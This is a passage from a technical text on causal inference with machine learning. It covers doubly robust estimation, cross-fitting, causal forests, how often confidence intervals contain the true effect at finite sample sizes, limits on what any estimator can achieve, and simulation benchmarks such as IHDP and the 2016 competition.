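The lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, is a simple example of the condition. If only k covariates matter, its error is about √(k/n), ignoring logarithms. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the product condition requires the number of covariates that matter for treatment, multiplied by the number that matter for the outcome, to be well below n. With 10,000 patients and a treatment that depends on five covariates, a few hundred covariates could matter for the outcome. Without cross-fitting, the sum of the squares of the two numbers must be well below n, so each number would have to be well below 100 in this example.

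### Plug-in estimates

A plug-in estimate of the ATE averages μ̂1 − μ̂0 over the patients, with no further correction. Its bias is the average error of μ̂1 minus the average error of μ̂0, so it is of the same order as the nuisance error. Machine-learning methods typically have errors that shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2). Their regularization stabilizes predictions but also biases them.

For example, suppose every nuisance error is n^(−0.3), σ is 1, the plug-in bias equals the nuisance error, and the doubly robust bias equals the product of two such errors. The table gives each bias in standard errors and the resulting coverage of a 95% interval.

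| Patients | Plug-in bias | Plug-in coverage | Doubly robust bias | Doubly robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 29% | 0.63 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 0% | 0.40 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 0% | 0.25 | 94% |

The plug-in estimate gets more accurate with more data, as its bias falls from 0.25 to 0.016. But its standard error falls faster, so its confidence interval contains the true effect less and less often.

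The doubly robust score behaves differently because it has a property called Neyman orthogonality, named after a 1959 paper by Neyman. A score has this property if the derivative of its average with respect to errors in the nuisance functions is zero at the truth, so small errors leave the average unchanged to first order. In the earlier example with errors in both the propensity and the treated outcome, Γ was off by 0.25, and a plug-in estimate would have been off by 1. With errors a tenth as large, the plug-in estimate is off by 0.1 and Γ by 0.002.

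Zivich and Breskin (2020), in *Machine learning for causal inference*, compared plug-in and cross-fitted doubly robust estimates on 2,000 simulated samples of 3,000 people, in which statins affected the risk of cardiovascular disease. Both approaches used the same combination of machine-learning methods for the nuisance functions. The plug-in estimate had a bias of 0.026, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 56.5% of the time. The doubly robust estimate had a bias of −0.001, and its intervals contained the true effect 95.6% of the time. When Zivich and Breskin gave the plug-in approach the correct formula for the outcome, it was unbiased, and its estimates varied less than the doubly robust ones, with a standard deviation of 0.017 against 0.021. This is consistent with the efficiency result, which applies to analysts who don't know the formula.

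### Why the split matters

Chernozhukov and colleagues show with an artificial example that an orthogonal score can still fail without cross-fitting. The outcome is Y = θW + g(X) + noise, so the treatment W adds the same θ for everyone, and the analyst needs to estimate g. The learning method in the example finds g perfectly, except that for each patient in its training data it adds a small fraction δ of that patient's own Y − g(X).

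This method biases the estimated treatment effect even when its own error shrinks far faster than the product condition requires. If δ is N^(−0.4), where N is the number of patients, that error shrinks almost as fast as N^(−1/2). But Y − g(X) includes the treatment effect, so when the analyst subtracts the estimate of g from Y for the same patients, this also removes a fraction δ of the effect, and the estimated effect is (1 − δ) times what it should be. With 10,000 patients and an effect of 1, the estimate is too low by 0.025. If the standard error is 1/√N, that is 2.5 standard errors, and with a million patients the bias grows to 4 standard errors.

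Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated this case. Their estimates from the full sample were clearly too low. They then fitted g on one half of the sample, estimated the effect on the other, swapped the halves and averaged the two estimates. This removed the bias without widening the spread of the estimates.

The result of a cross-fitted analysis depends somewhat on how the records are randomly divided. In one simulated dataset, Zivich and Breskin's estimates ranged from −0.15 to −0.08 over 100 random divisions. They reported the median estimate, as Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend, and added the variation between divisions to the standard error. They also fitted the propensity model and the outcome model on separate thirds of the data, which removes a further, smaller bias from fitting both models to the same patients.

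### What a test set can still rank

The analyst can still choose propensity and outcome models by their prediction error on held-out records, as when comparing models of τ(x). Test sets therefore help the analyst choose the models used in the last step of a causal analysis, even though no test set can be used to score that step.

The 2017 paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues does this in a study of 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that some American employers offer. Households eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than ineligible households (standard error $1,413), but they also differed in income and in other ways. After adjustment for nine characteristics, with five-fold cross-fitting, the estimated effect of eligibility ranged from $6,964 with the lasso to $8,104 with a random forest, and three other learning methods gave values in between. The standard errors were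 between about $1,200 and $1,700. Using the method that predicted best out of sample for each nuisance function gave an estimate of $7,890.

The theory predicts this agreement between methods when all of them estimate the nuisance functions reasonably well. The agreement is not evidence about hidden confounding, because all the methods adjust for the same nine characteristics. The economists James Poterba, Steven Venti and David Wise argued for unconfoundedness on the grounds that, when these plans were new, people chose jobs for the pay and other features and gave little thought to whether the employer had a plan. If keen savers did seek out employers with plans, all the estimates would be too high.

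A test score also can't establish whether the nuisance models are accurate enough, because it includes noise that no model could remove. For a propensity model, that noise is E[e(1 − e)], the unpredictable part of who gets treated, and nobody knows its size. A test error of 0.21 could come from a perfect model if the noise is 0.21, or from a model with a root mean square error of 0.1 if the noise is 0.20. With 10,000 patients, a root mean square error of 0.1 is right at the n^(−1/4) borderline. Comparing test errors would show that a rival model with a test error of 0.22 is worse, but not whether the better model is accurate enough.

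### Effects for one kind of patient

Every patient contributes to an estimate of the ATE, but an estimate of τ(x) depends mostly on patients who have covariates close to x. Wager and Athey proved a large-sample result for causal forest estimates of τ(x).

A causal tree divides patients into groups, called leaves, using splits such as "older than 60". In each leaf it subtracts the mean outcome of the untreated from the mean outcome of the treated. If the leaf is small enough, its patients have nearly the same covariates, so under unconfoundedness they are almost like participants in a small randomized trial. A causal forest grows thousands of trees, each on a random subsample of s patients, and averages their estimates at x.

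Using the same outcomes to choose the splits and to estimate the effects would bias the result. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a tree compares 20 non-overlapping groups whose estimated effects each have a standard error of 1. The largest of the 20 estimates averages about 1.87, so if the tree splits off that group and keeps its estimate, the drug appears to help. An honest tree, in Wager and Athey's term, uses each patient's outcome either to place splits or to estimate effects, but not both. When the effect in the chosen group is estimated from other patients, the estimate averages zero. In one version, half of each subsample is used to place the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. Each tree draws and divides a new subsample, so a patient used to place splits in one tree can be used to estimate effects in another.

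Wager and Athey prove that a forest of honest trees gives an estimate at a fixed x that is consistent and asymptotically normal around τ(x), and that the analyst can estimate its variance consistently. The theorem assumes unconfoundedness and overlap, independent patients, and covariates spread over their whole range. The mean outcomes μ1(x) and μ0(x) may not jump or be arbitrarily steep. Every split must leave a minimum share of the patients on each side, and every covariate must have some chance of being chosen for a split.

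The subsample size s must also grow at the right rate as n grows. If s is too small, the leaves stay wide, and the forest averages over patients who differ too much from x. If s is too close to n, the trees are nearly identical, and averaging them removes little noise. Wager and Athey illustrate this with an ordinary random forest that predicts an outcome at a corner of the range of two covariates. Its bias scales as 1/√s and its variance as s/n. The table shows the values for 10,000 records if these rates were exact.

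| Subsample size s | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.025 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.101 | 95% |

The forest with subsamples of 100 is the most accurate, and we would choose it using a test set, but its confidence intervals are too narrow to account for the bias in its estimates. The forest with subsamples of 1,000 has valid intervals but five times the mean squared error.

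To control this bias, Wager and Athey's theorem requires s to grow almost as fast as n. In the most favourable case it covers, s must grow faster than about n^0.94 with two covariates and n^0.99 with ten. The variance is roughly proportional to s/n, so the intervals narrow slowly as data are added. Wager and Athey expect a weaker requirement to be enough if only a few covariates matter. In one of their simulations, with 500 records, the coverage of 95% intervals fell from 95% with two covariates to 85% with thirty.

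The guarantee also holds only for a single x chosen in advance. If a hospital computes valid 95% intervals for 1,000 patients, it should expect about 50 of the intervals to miss τ(x). If an analyst then selects the patients with the largest estimated effects, more than 5% of those patients' intervals will miss.

### Proof and performance

Choosing a forest's subsample size to minimize test error and choosing it to get valid intervals reflect two traditions in data analysis, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001 as two cultures. In one, the analyst assumes that a statistical model generated the data and estimates its parameters. In the other, the analyst treats the process that generated the data as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman accused statisticians of relying almost entirely on assumed models, and he said this had led to "irrelevant theory,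 questionable conclusions".

Athey and Imbens think that the charge no longer fits statistics, where machine learning is now standard, but that economics has changed more slowly. Economics journals expect proofs of a method's consistency, normality and efficiency, which many machine-learning methods lack. Machine-learning researchers compare methods on specific datasets to see what works. No theorem shows that neural networks are uniformly better than random forests at prediction, or the reverse, and Athey and Imbens doubt that one will appear soon. They argue that analysts shouldn't dismiss a method that predicts better than the alternatives just because it lacks valid confidence intervals. But they say valid intervals matter for an average treatment effect, since the uncertainty may affect whether anyone should adopt the treatment.

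Proofs about a procedure also offer less protection than they seem to if the analyst doesn't follow it. Athey writes that economists often try dozens or even hundreds of versions of a model and report two or three, which invalidates the published confidence intervals. A machine-learning algorithm can search through many models by fixed rules that the analyst can describe in full. With sample splitting, the theory can then account for the whole search.

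Breiman argues that analysts can accept an algorithm they don't understand if it performs well on a test set. That is a strong argument for using machine learning to estimate nuisance functions, but it doesn't extend to the effect itself, because analysts can't check an effect estimate's accuracy on the data they have. Double machine learning therefore uses test performance to choose the nuisance models and proof to justify the step from those models to the effect.

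### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof for the ATE used unconfoundedness to replace the mean outcome of treated patients with μ1(x). Without that assumption, the procedure estimates a measure of association, and Chernozhukov and colleagues noted in 2016 that the same theory still applies. In World B, where the drug has no effect, the average of Γ is an efficient estimate of that measure, and with 10,000 records the typical 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.22. Zivich and Breskin describe machine learning as relaxing only the assumption that the analyst has specified the nuisance models correctly.

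Overlap enters the proof through ε. The bound on the bias contains the factor 2/ε, which is 20 if every patient's chance of treatment is between 10% and 90%, and 200 if it can be as low as 1%. Weak overlap also increases the sampling noise, because σ² contains the outcome variances divided by e and 1 − e. The 401(k) study trimmed propensity scores at 0.01 and 0.99 for this reason. Recording more covariates can make unconfoundedness more believable, but it can also make treatment easier to predict, which pushes propensity scores towards 0 and 1.

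The remaining condition concerns how fast the nuisance models improve as the sample grows. The 2017 paper says that case-dependent rates exist for the most common learning methods. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) says that only coarse rates are available for many promising methods. Known rates also depend on assumptions about the functions being estimated. If all we know about a function of ten covariates is that its steepness is limited, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/12), so at that rate halving the error takes 4,096 times as many patients. Reaching n^(−1/4) with ten covariates requires a much smoother function, or one that depends on only a few of them.

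A rate also omits the constant that multiplies it. Suppose both nuisance errors are 2 × n^(−0.3), which satisfies the product condition, and the bias again equals their product. With 10,000 patients, each error is about 0.13. If σ is 1, the bias is 1.6 standard errors, and a 95% interval covers the true effect about 64% of the time. The bias falls below half a standard error only when the sample exceeds a billion patients.

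## Checking whether the large-sample guarantee holds at a given sample size

A 95% confidence interval around a doubly robust estimate has 95% coverage only if the estimate's bias is small compared with its standard error. If the bias is δ standard errors and the estimates follow a bell curve, the actual coverage is

Φ(1.96 − δ) − Φ(−1.96 − δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A bias of half a standard error costs only three points of coverage, but a bias of two standard errors leaves 48%, and three leave 15%. The theory gives conditions under which δ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It doesn't give the value of δ for the patients an analyst actually has.

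### From nuisance errors to coverage

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, each with a 50% chance of treatment. Outcomes vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1, and the effect is the same for everyone. Then σ² is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, and the standard error is 2/100 = 0.02. If the propensity model and both outcome models are too high by δ for every patient, the bias of Γ is about 4δ².

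| Error in each nuisance function | Bias of the estimated ATE | Bias in standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 2 | 48% |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 1% |

These are the worst cases for each error size. The bias is an average of products of the propensity and outcome errors, so it cancels if the outcome models predict too high as often as too low among patients whose estimated propensity is too high. With errors of 0.1, coverage could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 95%.

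The analysis output doesn't show which row applies, because the reported standard error is about 0.02 in every row. The outcome models' test errors don't help either, because they include noise of unknown size and are too imprecise. Being off by 0.1 instead of 0.05 raises a model's expected squared error only from 1.0025 to 1.01, but with 10,000 test records and normally distributed outcomes, each measured error has a standard error of about 0.014.

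With 40,000 patients and errors still at 0.1, the standard error falls to 0.01, so the bias is now four standard errors and coverage falls to 2%.

### Coverage with 200 to 5,000 records

Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, measured coverage directly by simulating data in which treatment raises everyone's outcome by 6 points. They generated 200 datasets at each sample size of 200, 1,200 and 5,000 records. Four independent, normally distributed confounders, X₁ to X₄, raise both the chance of treatment and the outcome. The log-odds of treatment are −1 plus 0.56 times the sum of the confounders. The outcome is 120 plus 3 times that sum, plus 6 for treated people, plus noise with a standard deviation of 6.

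In the simple scenario, the learners are given the four confounders, so ordinary regressions have exactly the right form. In the complex scenario, they get only four transformed versions: exp(X₁/2), X₂/(1 + exp(X₁)) + 10, (X₁X₃/25 + 0.6)³ and (X₂ + X₄ + 20)². Someone who knew these formulas could recover the original confounders, so unconfoundedness still holds, but the nuisance functions are much harder to learn.

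The design goes back to Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, who studied how to estimate a population mean when some outcomes are missing. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, point out that this is equivalent to estimating the mean of a potential outcome when there is no hidden confounding.

Weckstein and colleagues compared several kinds of nuisance learner:

- Parametric regression, meaning logistic regression for treatment and linear regression for the outcome.
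- A random forest and the highly adaptive lasso, a flexible form of penalized regression.
- Three ensembles, which combine the predictions of several learners. The "lightweight" and "default" ensembles include parametric regressions, while the "flexible" one uses random forests, boosted trees and smooth curves.
- TabPFN and Mitra, two neural networks pre-trained on synthetic tables. They take the analyst's records as input and predict new ones without further training.

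The main estimator was targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE). It is doubly robust, like the average of Γ, but it adjusts the outcome predictions themselves instead of adding a correction to them.

With cross-fitting and averaged over the three sample sizes, coverage in the simple scenario was 96% for parametric regression, 92% for the flexible ensemble, and 95% to 96% for the pre-trained models. In the complex scenario, it was 25% to 50% for the ensembles that include parametric regressions, 66% for the flexible ensemble, and 90% to 91% for the pre-trained models. The table shows the complex scenario with 1,200 records. Its fourth column applies the coverage formula to each learner's bias and standard error, calculated as the average width of its 95% intervals divided by 3.92.

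| Learner | Bias (% of the effect) | Interval width | Coverage from the formula | Observed coverage | Observed without cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra | 3.2 | 1.95 | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| TabPFN | 6.0 | 2.20 | 90% | 93% | 86% |
| Flexible ensemble | 12.2 | 2.02 | 70% | 69% | 44% |
| Highly adaptive lasso | 17.3 | 1.90 | 43% | 43% | 40% |
| Lightweight ensemble | 17.9 | 1.95 | 42% | 42% | 41% |
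| Random forest | 18.9 | 2.17 | 46% | 47% | 14% |
| Default ensemble | 21.6 | 1.96 | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Parametric regression | 30.2 | 1.95 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The formula's predicted coverage is within three percentage points of the observed coverage for every learner, so bias explains nearly all of the shortfall. The interval widths are also almost the same. Parametric regression and Mitra intervals both average 1.95 points wide, but one method's intervals contain the true effect 5% of the time and the other's 94%.

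The conventional learners' coverage tended to fall as the sample grew, because their bias shrank more slowly than the standard error. Going from 1,200 to 5,000 records roughly halves the standard error, but the flexible ensemble's bias only fell from 12% to between 8% and 10%. TabPFN's bias fell below 2%.

Without cross-fitting, the flexible learners' standard errors were too small because the models were fitted to the same records used to estimate the effect. The random forest lost the most coverage. TabPFN was nearly well calibrated at 1,200 records but not at 200, where its coverage in the simple scenario was 66%, 27.5 points lower than with cross-fitting. Its propensity model had partly memorized who received the treatment. It gave a treated patient a higher propensity than an untreated one at least 95% of the time when both came from its own input records, but only about 70% of the time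 on held-out records. In a second simulation, based on the 2016 competition data and using 1,000 records at a time, TabPFN's average coverage without cross-fitting was 58% with TMLE and 85% with the average of Γ. Cross-fitting can also make intervals too wide. With 1,200 records in the simple scenario, it widened TabPFN's intervals from 1.80 to 2.15 and raised their coverage from 94% to 98%.

These results favour pre-trained models as a default, but they don't guarantee coverage elsewhere. Weckstein and colleagues expect performance to depend on how well the synthetic tables used in pre-training represent the data being analysed. An analyst also doesn't know whether real records resemble the simple scenario or the complex one.

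### Why no estimator is safe for every population

Better estimators can't solve this problem in general. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov proved in 1997 that if at least one covariate is continuous, no estimator of the ATE is uniformly consistent under unconfoundedness and overlap alone. This means no sample size is large enough to make an estimator reliable for every population that satisfies the two assumptions. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) restates the result.

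One of Aronow and colleagues' simulations shows why. The only covariate is a number between 0 and 1, which the analyst records. With n records, the simulation divides this range into 100n narrow bins. In every second bin, patients have a 90% chance of treatment and a 90% chance of recovery, and in the others both chances are 10%. The treatment has no effect. With 10,000 records there are a million bins, and only about 50 pairs of patients share one, so the analyst has almost no way to see the pattern.

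Among treated patients, 90% come from the bins with high chances, so their recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The rate among untreated patients is 18%. The records therefore look like those of a trial in which a coin toss decided treatment and the drug raised recovery from 18% to 82%. A learner that averages over neighbouring patients will estimate a propensity of 0.5 everywhere. Γ will then average 0.64, with an interval of about ±0.015, although the true effect is zero. Because the records look alike, an estimator that correctly returned zero here would also return zero for the coin-toss trial, where the true effect is 0.64.

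Knowing the propensity score removes the difficulty, however jagged it is. Weighting each outcome by the true probabilities is unbiased in both cases. In the simulation, the root mean square error of this method fell from 0.028 with 1,000 records to 0.003 with 100,000. Robins and Ritov's work also leads to an interval that needs no limit theorem. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and every patient's chance of treatment is at least c, then the weighted estimate of the mean of Y(1), plus or minus

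√(log(2/α) / (2nc²)),

covers the true mean with probability at least 1 − α at any sample size. With 10,000 patients, a coin toss and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.027. The usual normal approximation gives about 0.017 when half the patients would recover, so the guarantee costs some precision.

Aronow and colleagues use these results to answer the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argued that we need not treat randomized trials as the gold standard once we understand how they remove confounding. They reply that a trial also makes it possible to estimate the effect reliably, which unconfoundedness alone does not. They also advise companies whose algorithms assign treatments at random with varying probabilities, as some recommender systems do, to store each unit's probability at the time of assignment. An analyst may be unable to reconstruct a complicated assignment function later.

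Few real populations alternate like the bins. Analysts usually assume that the nuisance functions are smooth, or that only a few covariates matter, and either assumption can rule out the bad cases. But by the same argument, they can't fully check these assumptions from the data.

### The limit for given nuisance models

Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, study a less extreme situation. The analyst has nuisance estimates from a black-box learner and assumes only that their root mean square errors are at most a and b. "Structure-agnostic" means that the analyst assumes nothing else about the functions, such as smoothness. They prove that every estimator then has a worst-case mean squared error of at least a constant times

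a²b² + 1/n.

The doubly robust approach matches this rate, so without more assumptions nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

A better formula could not remove the 0.04 bias in the first table's row for errors of 0.1. Suppose again that the pattern alternates between bins too narrow to see, but this time the chance of treatment is 0.6 or 0.4, and the mean outcomes are 0.1 above or below their average. The drug does nothing. Treated patients come from the high bins 60% of the time, so they average 0.02 above the overall mean, and untreated patients average 0.02 below it. The records look like those from a coin-toss trial of a drug with an effect of 0.04. Both populations are within about 0.1 of the same fitted models, and no method can tell which one produced the data.

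Balakrishnan and colleagues proved the bound for the average covariance between treatment and outcome given the covariates, which is closely related to the treatment effect. According to *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025), Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis proved a bound of a similar form for the average treatment effect (ATE).

If the analyst knows how smooth the nuisance functions are, higher-order estimators can improve the rate by estimating part of the remaining bias and subtracting it. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (Bonvini and colleagues, 2024) combines black-box nuisance estimates with some smoothness assumptions. Under certain conditions, its estimator converges much faster than the standard doubly robust one. It can also give valid intervals when one of the two nuisance estimates is inconsistent or converges slowly. Such methods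 replace an assumption about the learner's error with one about the smoothness of the true functions.

### A test that can fail an interval but can't pass it

*On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2019) uses the idea behind higher-order estimators to check the coverage of a published confidence interval. The test requires the data and the fitted nuisance functions, but not the algorithm that produced those functions.

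A simplified version divides the patients in the estimation sample into groups by their covariates. If the propensity model is right on average within a group, its residuals W − ê average zero there, and the same holds for the outcome model and its residuals. Bias arises where both models are wrong. The analyst multiplies the two average residuals in each group and averages the products across groups to estimate the part of the bias that is detectable with that grouping. Liu and colleagues replace the groups with k functions of the covariates, and they multiply residuals from different patients because one patient's two residuals can be correlated even when both models are perfect.

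Suppose that in the hospital with 10,000 patients, both models are 0.1 too high for severe cases and 0.1 too low for mild ones. With 5,000 patients in each group, the average residuals have standard errors of about 0.007 for treatment and 0.014 for the outcome, so errors of 0.1 are obvious. If the errors instead alternate between too high and too low across tiny bins, they nearly cancel within each group, so the average residuals are near zero and the test misses them, even though the estimate has the same bias.

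The method gives its clearest results when the target is the average variance of treatment given the covariates. The bias is then an average of squares, so the part the test can't detect can only add to the part it can. Liu and colleagues simulated this case with two covariates, using 5,000 records to fit the nuisance functions and 5,000 for estimation. The standard 90% interval contained the true value in none of 100 samples, because the bias was about 14 standard errors. With 128 functions, the test detected a bias of more than 0.75 standard errors in every sample, and with 256 functions it detected more than 1.5. A bias of 1.5 standard errors limits a 90% interval to 55.6% coverage. Subtracting the estimated bias improved the interval's coverage, but only to 46% with 4,096 functions.

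For the ATE, the visible and hidden parts can have opposite signs and cancel, so a large visible part doesn't prove that the total is large. Liu and colleagues offer two ways to proceed. The analyst can assume that near-perfect cancellation doesn't happen, which they call faithfulness. Without that assumption, the test can still undermine the usual justification for the interval, which is that the product of the two root mean square errors is small compared with the standard error. The visible part can't exceed that product, so a large visible part refutes this justification, even if the interval happens to be valid.

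Failing to detect bias is not evidence of good coverage, however large the sample. Liu and colleagues stress that, without assumptions about the nuisance functions, no method can put a useful upper limit on the bias. They call this a skeptic's stance and argue that criticism is justified even when the critic has nothing better to offer.

### Diagnostics for ordinary analyses

An analyst can run some simpler checks on almost any dataset, starting with overlap. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 patients had a 0.1% chance of treatment and the rest had a 50% chance. In about 90% of samples, none of the 100 gets treated. The reported standard error is then about 0.02, although the estimate's true standard deviation is 0.037, and the treated outcomes for those 100 patients are extrapolated entirely from other patients. A plot of the estimated propensities, drawn separately for treated and untreated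 patients, may reveal such a group as a cluster of untreated patients near zero with no treated patients beside them. The plot should use cross-fitted propensities, because a model that has memorized the treatments, as TabPFN did with 200 records, makes overlap look much worse than it is.

Extreme weights are a related warning sign. The effective sample size summarizes their effect and equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 4,950 treated patients have a weight of 2 and one has a weight of 100, the effective number of treated patients is 3,356. Many analysts cap the weights, as Weckstein and colleagues did by clipping propensities to the range 0.025 to 0.975. This reduces noise but weakens the correction for errors in the outcome model. For a patient whose true chance of treatment is 0.1%, raising the propensity to 2.5% leaves 96% of the error in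 the predicted treated outcome uncorrected. Analysts can instead change the target to the variance-weighted effect, which weights each patient by e(x)(1 − e(x)), so patients who almost never or almost always get the treatment contribute little.

Analysts also check whether weighting makes the treated and untreated groups similar in their recorded covariates. In the complex scenario, Weckstein and colleagues found that this was a weak guide to bias. Parametric regression balanced the transformed covariates well but left the original confounders unbalanced, and its bias was high. Comparing squares and products of the covariates as well as their means makes the check stricter, but it still covers only the functions the analyst thinks to include.

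Repeating the random split used in cross-fitting, as Zivich and Breskin did, shows how much the estimate depends on the particular split. A few repeats may not be enough, because in their study the results from flexible learners were unstable with only a few divisions of the data. Repeated splitting also can't detect a bias that every split shares. When Zivich and Breskin used regressions that left out necessary nonlinear terms and interactions, the estimates stayed biased after cross-fitting.

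Changing the learner can expose some of that shared bias. In the complex scenario with 1,200 records, the average estimates from parametric regression and TabPFN differed by at least 24% of the effect, or nearly three standard errors. An analyst who saw this gap would know that at least one interval was wrong and could compare the learners' prediction errors on held-out records to judge which nuisance models were better. Agreement between learners is harder to interpret. The highly adaptive lasso, the random forest and the lightweight ensemble all had biases of 17% to 19%, and each learner's intervals missed the true effect more than half the time. If those biases had the same sign, the three average estimates were nearly identical.

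## Testing estimators on simulated data with known effects

In a simulation, the analyst sets the potential outcomes and so knows every effect. Suppose the analyst takes an untreated severe patient from the hospital's records, whose score is 5, and decides that the simulated drug adds 3 points for severe cases. The patient's Y(0) is then 5 and Y(1) is 8. A random draw determines whether the patient gets the simulated drug, and the estimator receives only the score that matches the draw. After doing the same for every patient, the analyst runs the estimator and compares its estimates with the known effects.

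The usual score is the root-mean-squared error in the CATE over n test patients,

√[(1/n) Σ (τ̂(Xᵢ) − τ(Xᵢ))²].

This is the square root of PEHE, although some papers call the root PEHE. It has the same units as the outcome. The full table also shows the bias of an estimated ATE and, over many simulated datasets, how often confidence intervals contain the true value.

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true effect, and that choice can favor some estimators over others. If the simulated effect rises in a straight line with age, linear models have an advantage, and if it jumps at 60, tree-based models do.

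### The IHDP benchmark

Jennifer Hill built the most widely used benchmark in 2011 from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomized trial of specialist child care for premature, low-birth-weight babies. The benchmark is semi-synthetic because the covariates and treatments are real but a formula generates the outcomes. Hill made treatment nonrandom by removing the treated children whose mothers were not white. That left 747 children, 139 treated and 608 untreated, with 25 covariates each.

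In the version that most papers use, the mean outcomes are

μ0(x) = exp((x + A)β) and μ1(x) = xβ − ω.

The vector β holds one random weight for each covariate. Each weight is 0 with probability 0.6, or 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with probability 0.1 each. The offset A is fixed, and the constant ω is reset in every run so that the average effect among treated children equals 4. Each run draws new weights, so IHDP is a family of datasets. Machine-learning papers usually average a model's error over 100 or 1,000 runs.

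The effect varies much more between children in some runs than in others. Ignoring the offset and writing s for xβ, the effect is s − eˢ − ω. If s lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then s − eˢ stays between −1.005 and −1, and the effect is practically the same for every child. If s ranges from 0 to 3, s − eˢ falls from −1 to −17.1. Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, found that the standard deviation of the true effect among test children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 runs. In the runs with the largest spread, the simulated care greatly harms some children, which doesn't fit the benefits that the original trial found.

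These extreme cases largely determine a plain average over runs. Suppose a forest has an error of 0.2 in 99 runs and 50 in the last, while a neural network has an error of 0.4 in the same 99 runs and 10 in the last. The network has the lower average error, 0.50 against 0.70, although the forest was better in 99 of the 100 runs. Curth and colleagues suggest scaling each run's error or comparing models run by run.

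Their study began with a puzzling result. In a 2017 paper that averaged over 1,000 runs, TARNet, a neural network with shared layers and separate outputs for treated and untreated units, had an error of 0.88. Wager and Athey's causal forest had an error of 3.8. Curth and colleagues found two reasons in the outcome formulas:

- A forest averages over nearby children, so it can't follow an exponential curve at its steep end, where few children lie.
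- A causal forest estimates the effect directly. This helps when the effect is a simpler function than the outcomes, but in IHDP the effect contains both the exponential and the linear part.

They then replaced μ1 with μ1 + μ0. This made the effect xβ − ω, which is linear in x, and left the children, treatments and untreated outcomes the same. The causal forest now did best throughout, and neural networks lost their clear advantage.

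### The 2016 competition

Researchers who propose an estimator usually also design the simulation that tests it. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference in which one group made the data and others submitted methods.

The organizers kept real covariates and simulated treatments and outcomes under many settings that varied in features such as overlap and how much effects differed between units. Entrants estimated the average effect among treated units, either by analysing datasets by hand or by submitting a single script that had to handle 7,700 datasets. Across 30 entries, the most consistent finding was that methods with flexible outcome models did better overall than those without. That finding depends partly on how complicated the organizers made the outcome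 formulas.

Researchers still use the competition. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) reuses it to test ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an AI model that writes code, partly because the entrants' code was never public and so is less likely to be in the model's training data. Machine-learning researchers also use the datasets to score estimates of τ(x). In a subset of these datasets, Curth and colleagues again found that the outcome formulas systematically favoured some algorithms.

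### Generative models fitted to real data

An analyst can learn outcome formulas from real records instead of writing them by hand. *RealCause* (Neal et al., 2020) trains a generative model, a neural network that produces new data resembling the real dataset it was trained on. The model generates outcomes with and without treatment for each unit, and its user can adjust features such as overlap.

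Neal and colleagues present extensive evidence that the generated data are realistic, but this evidence can only cover the columns that real data contain. A perfect generative model of the records from World B, where an unrecorded trait made a useless drug look helpful, would reproduce the recovery rates exactly but give the drug a true effect of 0.2. RealCause generates outcomes from the recorded covariates alone, so unconfoundedness holds in its data whether or not it held in the original.

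Even with unconfounded data, the fitted model can get the effect wrong. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained RealCause on IHDP, where the true ATE is known. They first reproduced the published result, an error of 0.17 when the true ATE was 4.02. With 20 random seeds on the same IHDP run, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. With one seed on 100 runs, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The ranking of estimators also changed with the seed and the run, so the best method in one version could be among the worst in another.

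Neal and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that analysts can tune causal estimators by cross-validation on a predictive score. In other simulations, Doutreligne and Varoquaux found that error on recorded outcomes was the worst criterion for choosing models. When simulations give conflicting results, an analyst has to consider which one is closer to the data at hand.

### How to make simulations rigorous

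Curth and colleagues still see a use for simulations, which let a researcher vary one feature at a time, such as the sample size or the amount of confounding, and learn why one method beats another. But they want papers to state which methods a benchmark favours, and to compare like with like. A new estimation strategy built on neural networks should be compared with older strategies that also use neural networks, since otherwise a gain could come from either the strategy or the networks.

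They also recommend adding a dataset in which both outcomes are real. The main example is Twins, a dataset of newborn twin pairs in which the heavier twin's outcome stands in for Y(1) and the lighter twin's for Y(0). But the benchmark covers only one question and relies on the assumption that the twins don't differ in any other way that affects the outcome.

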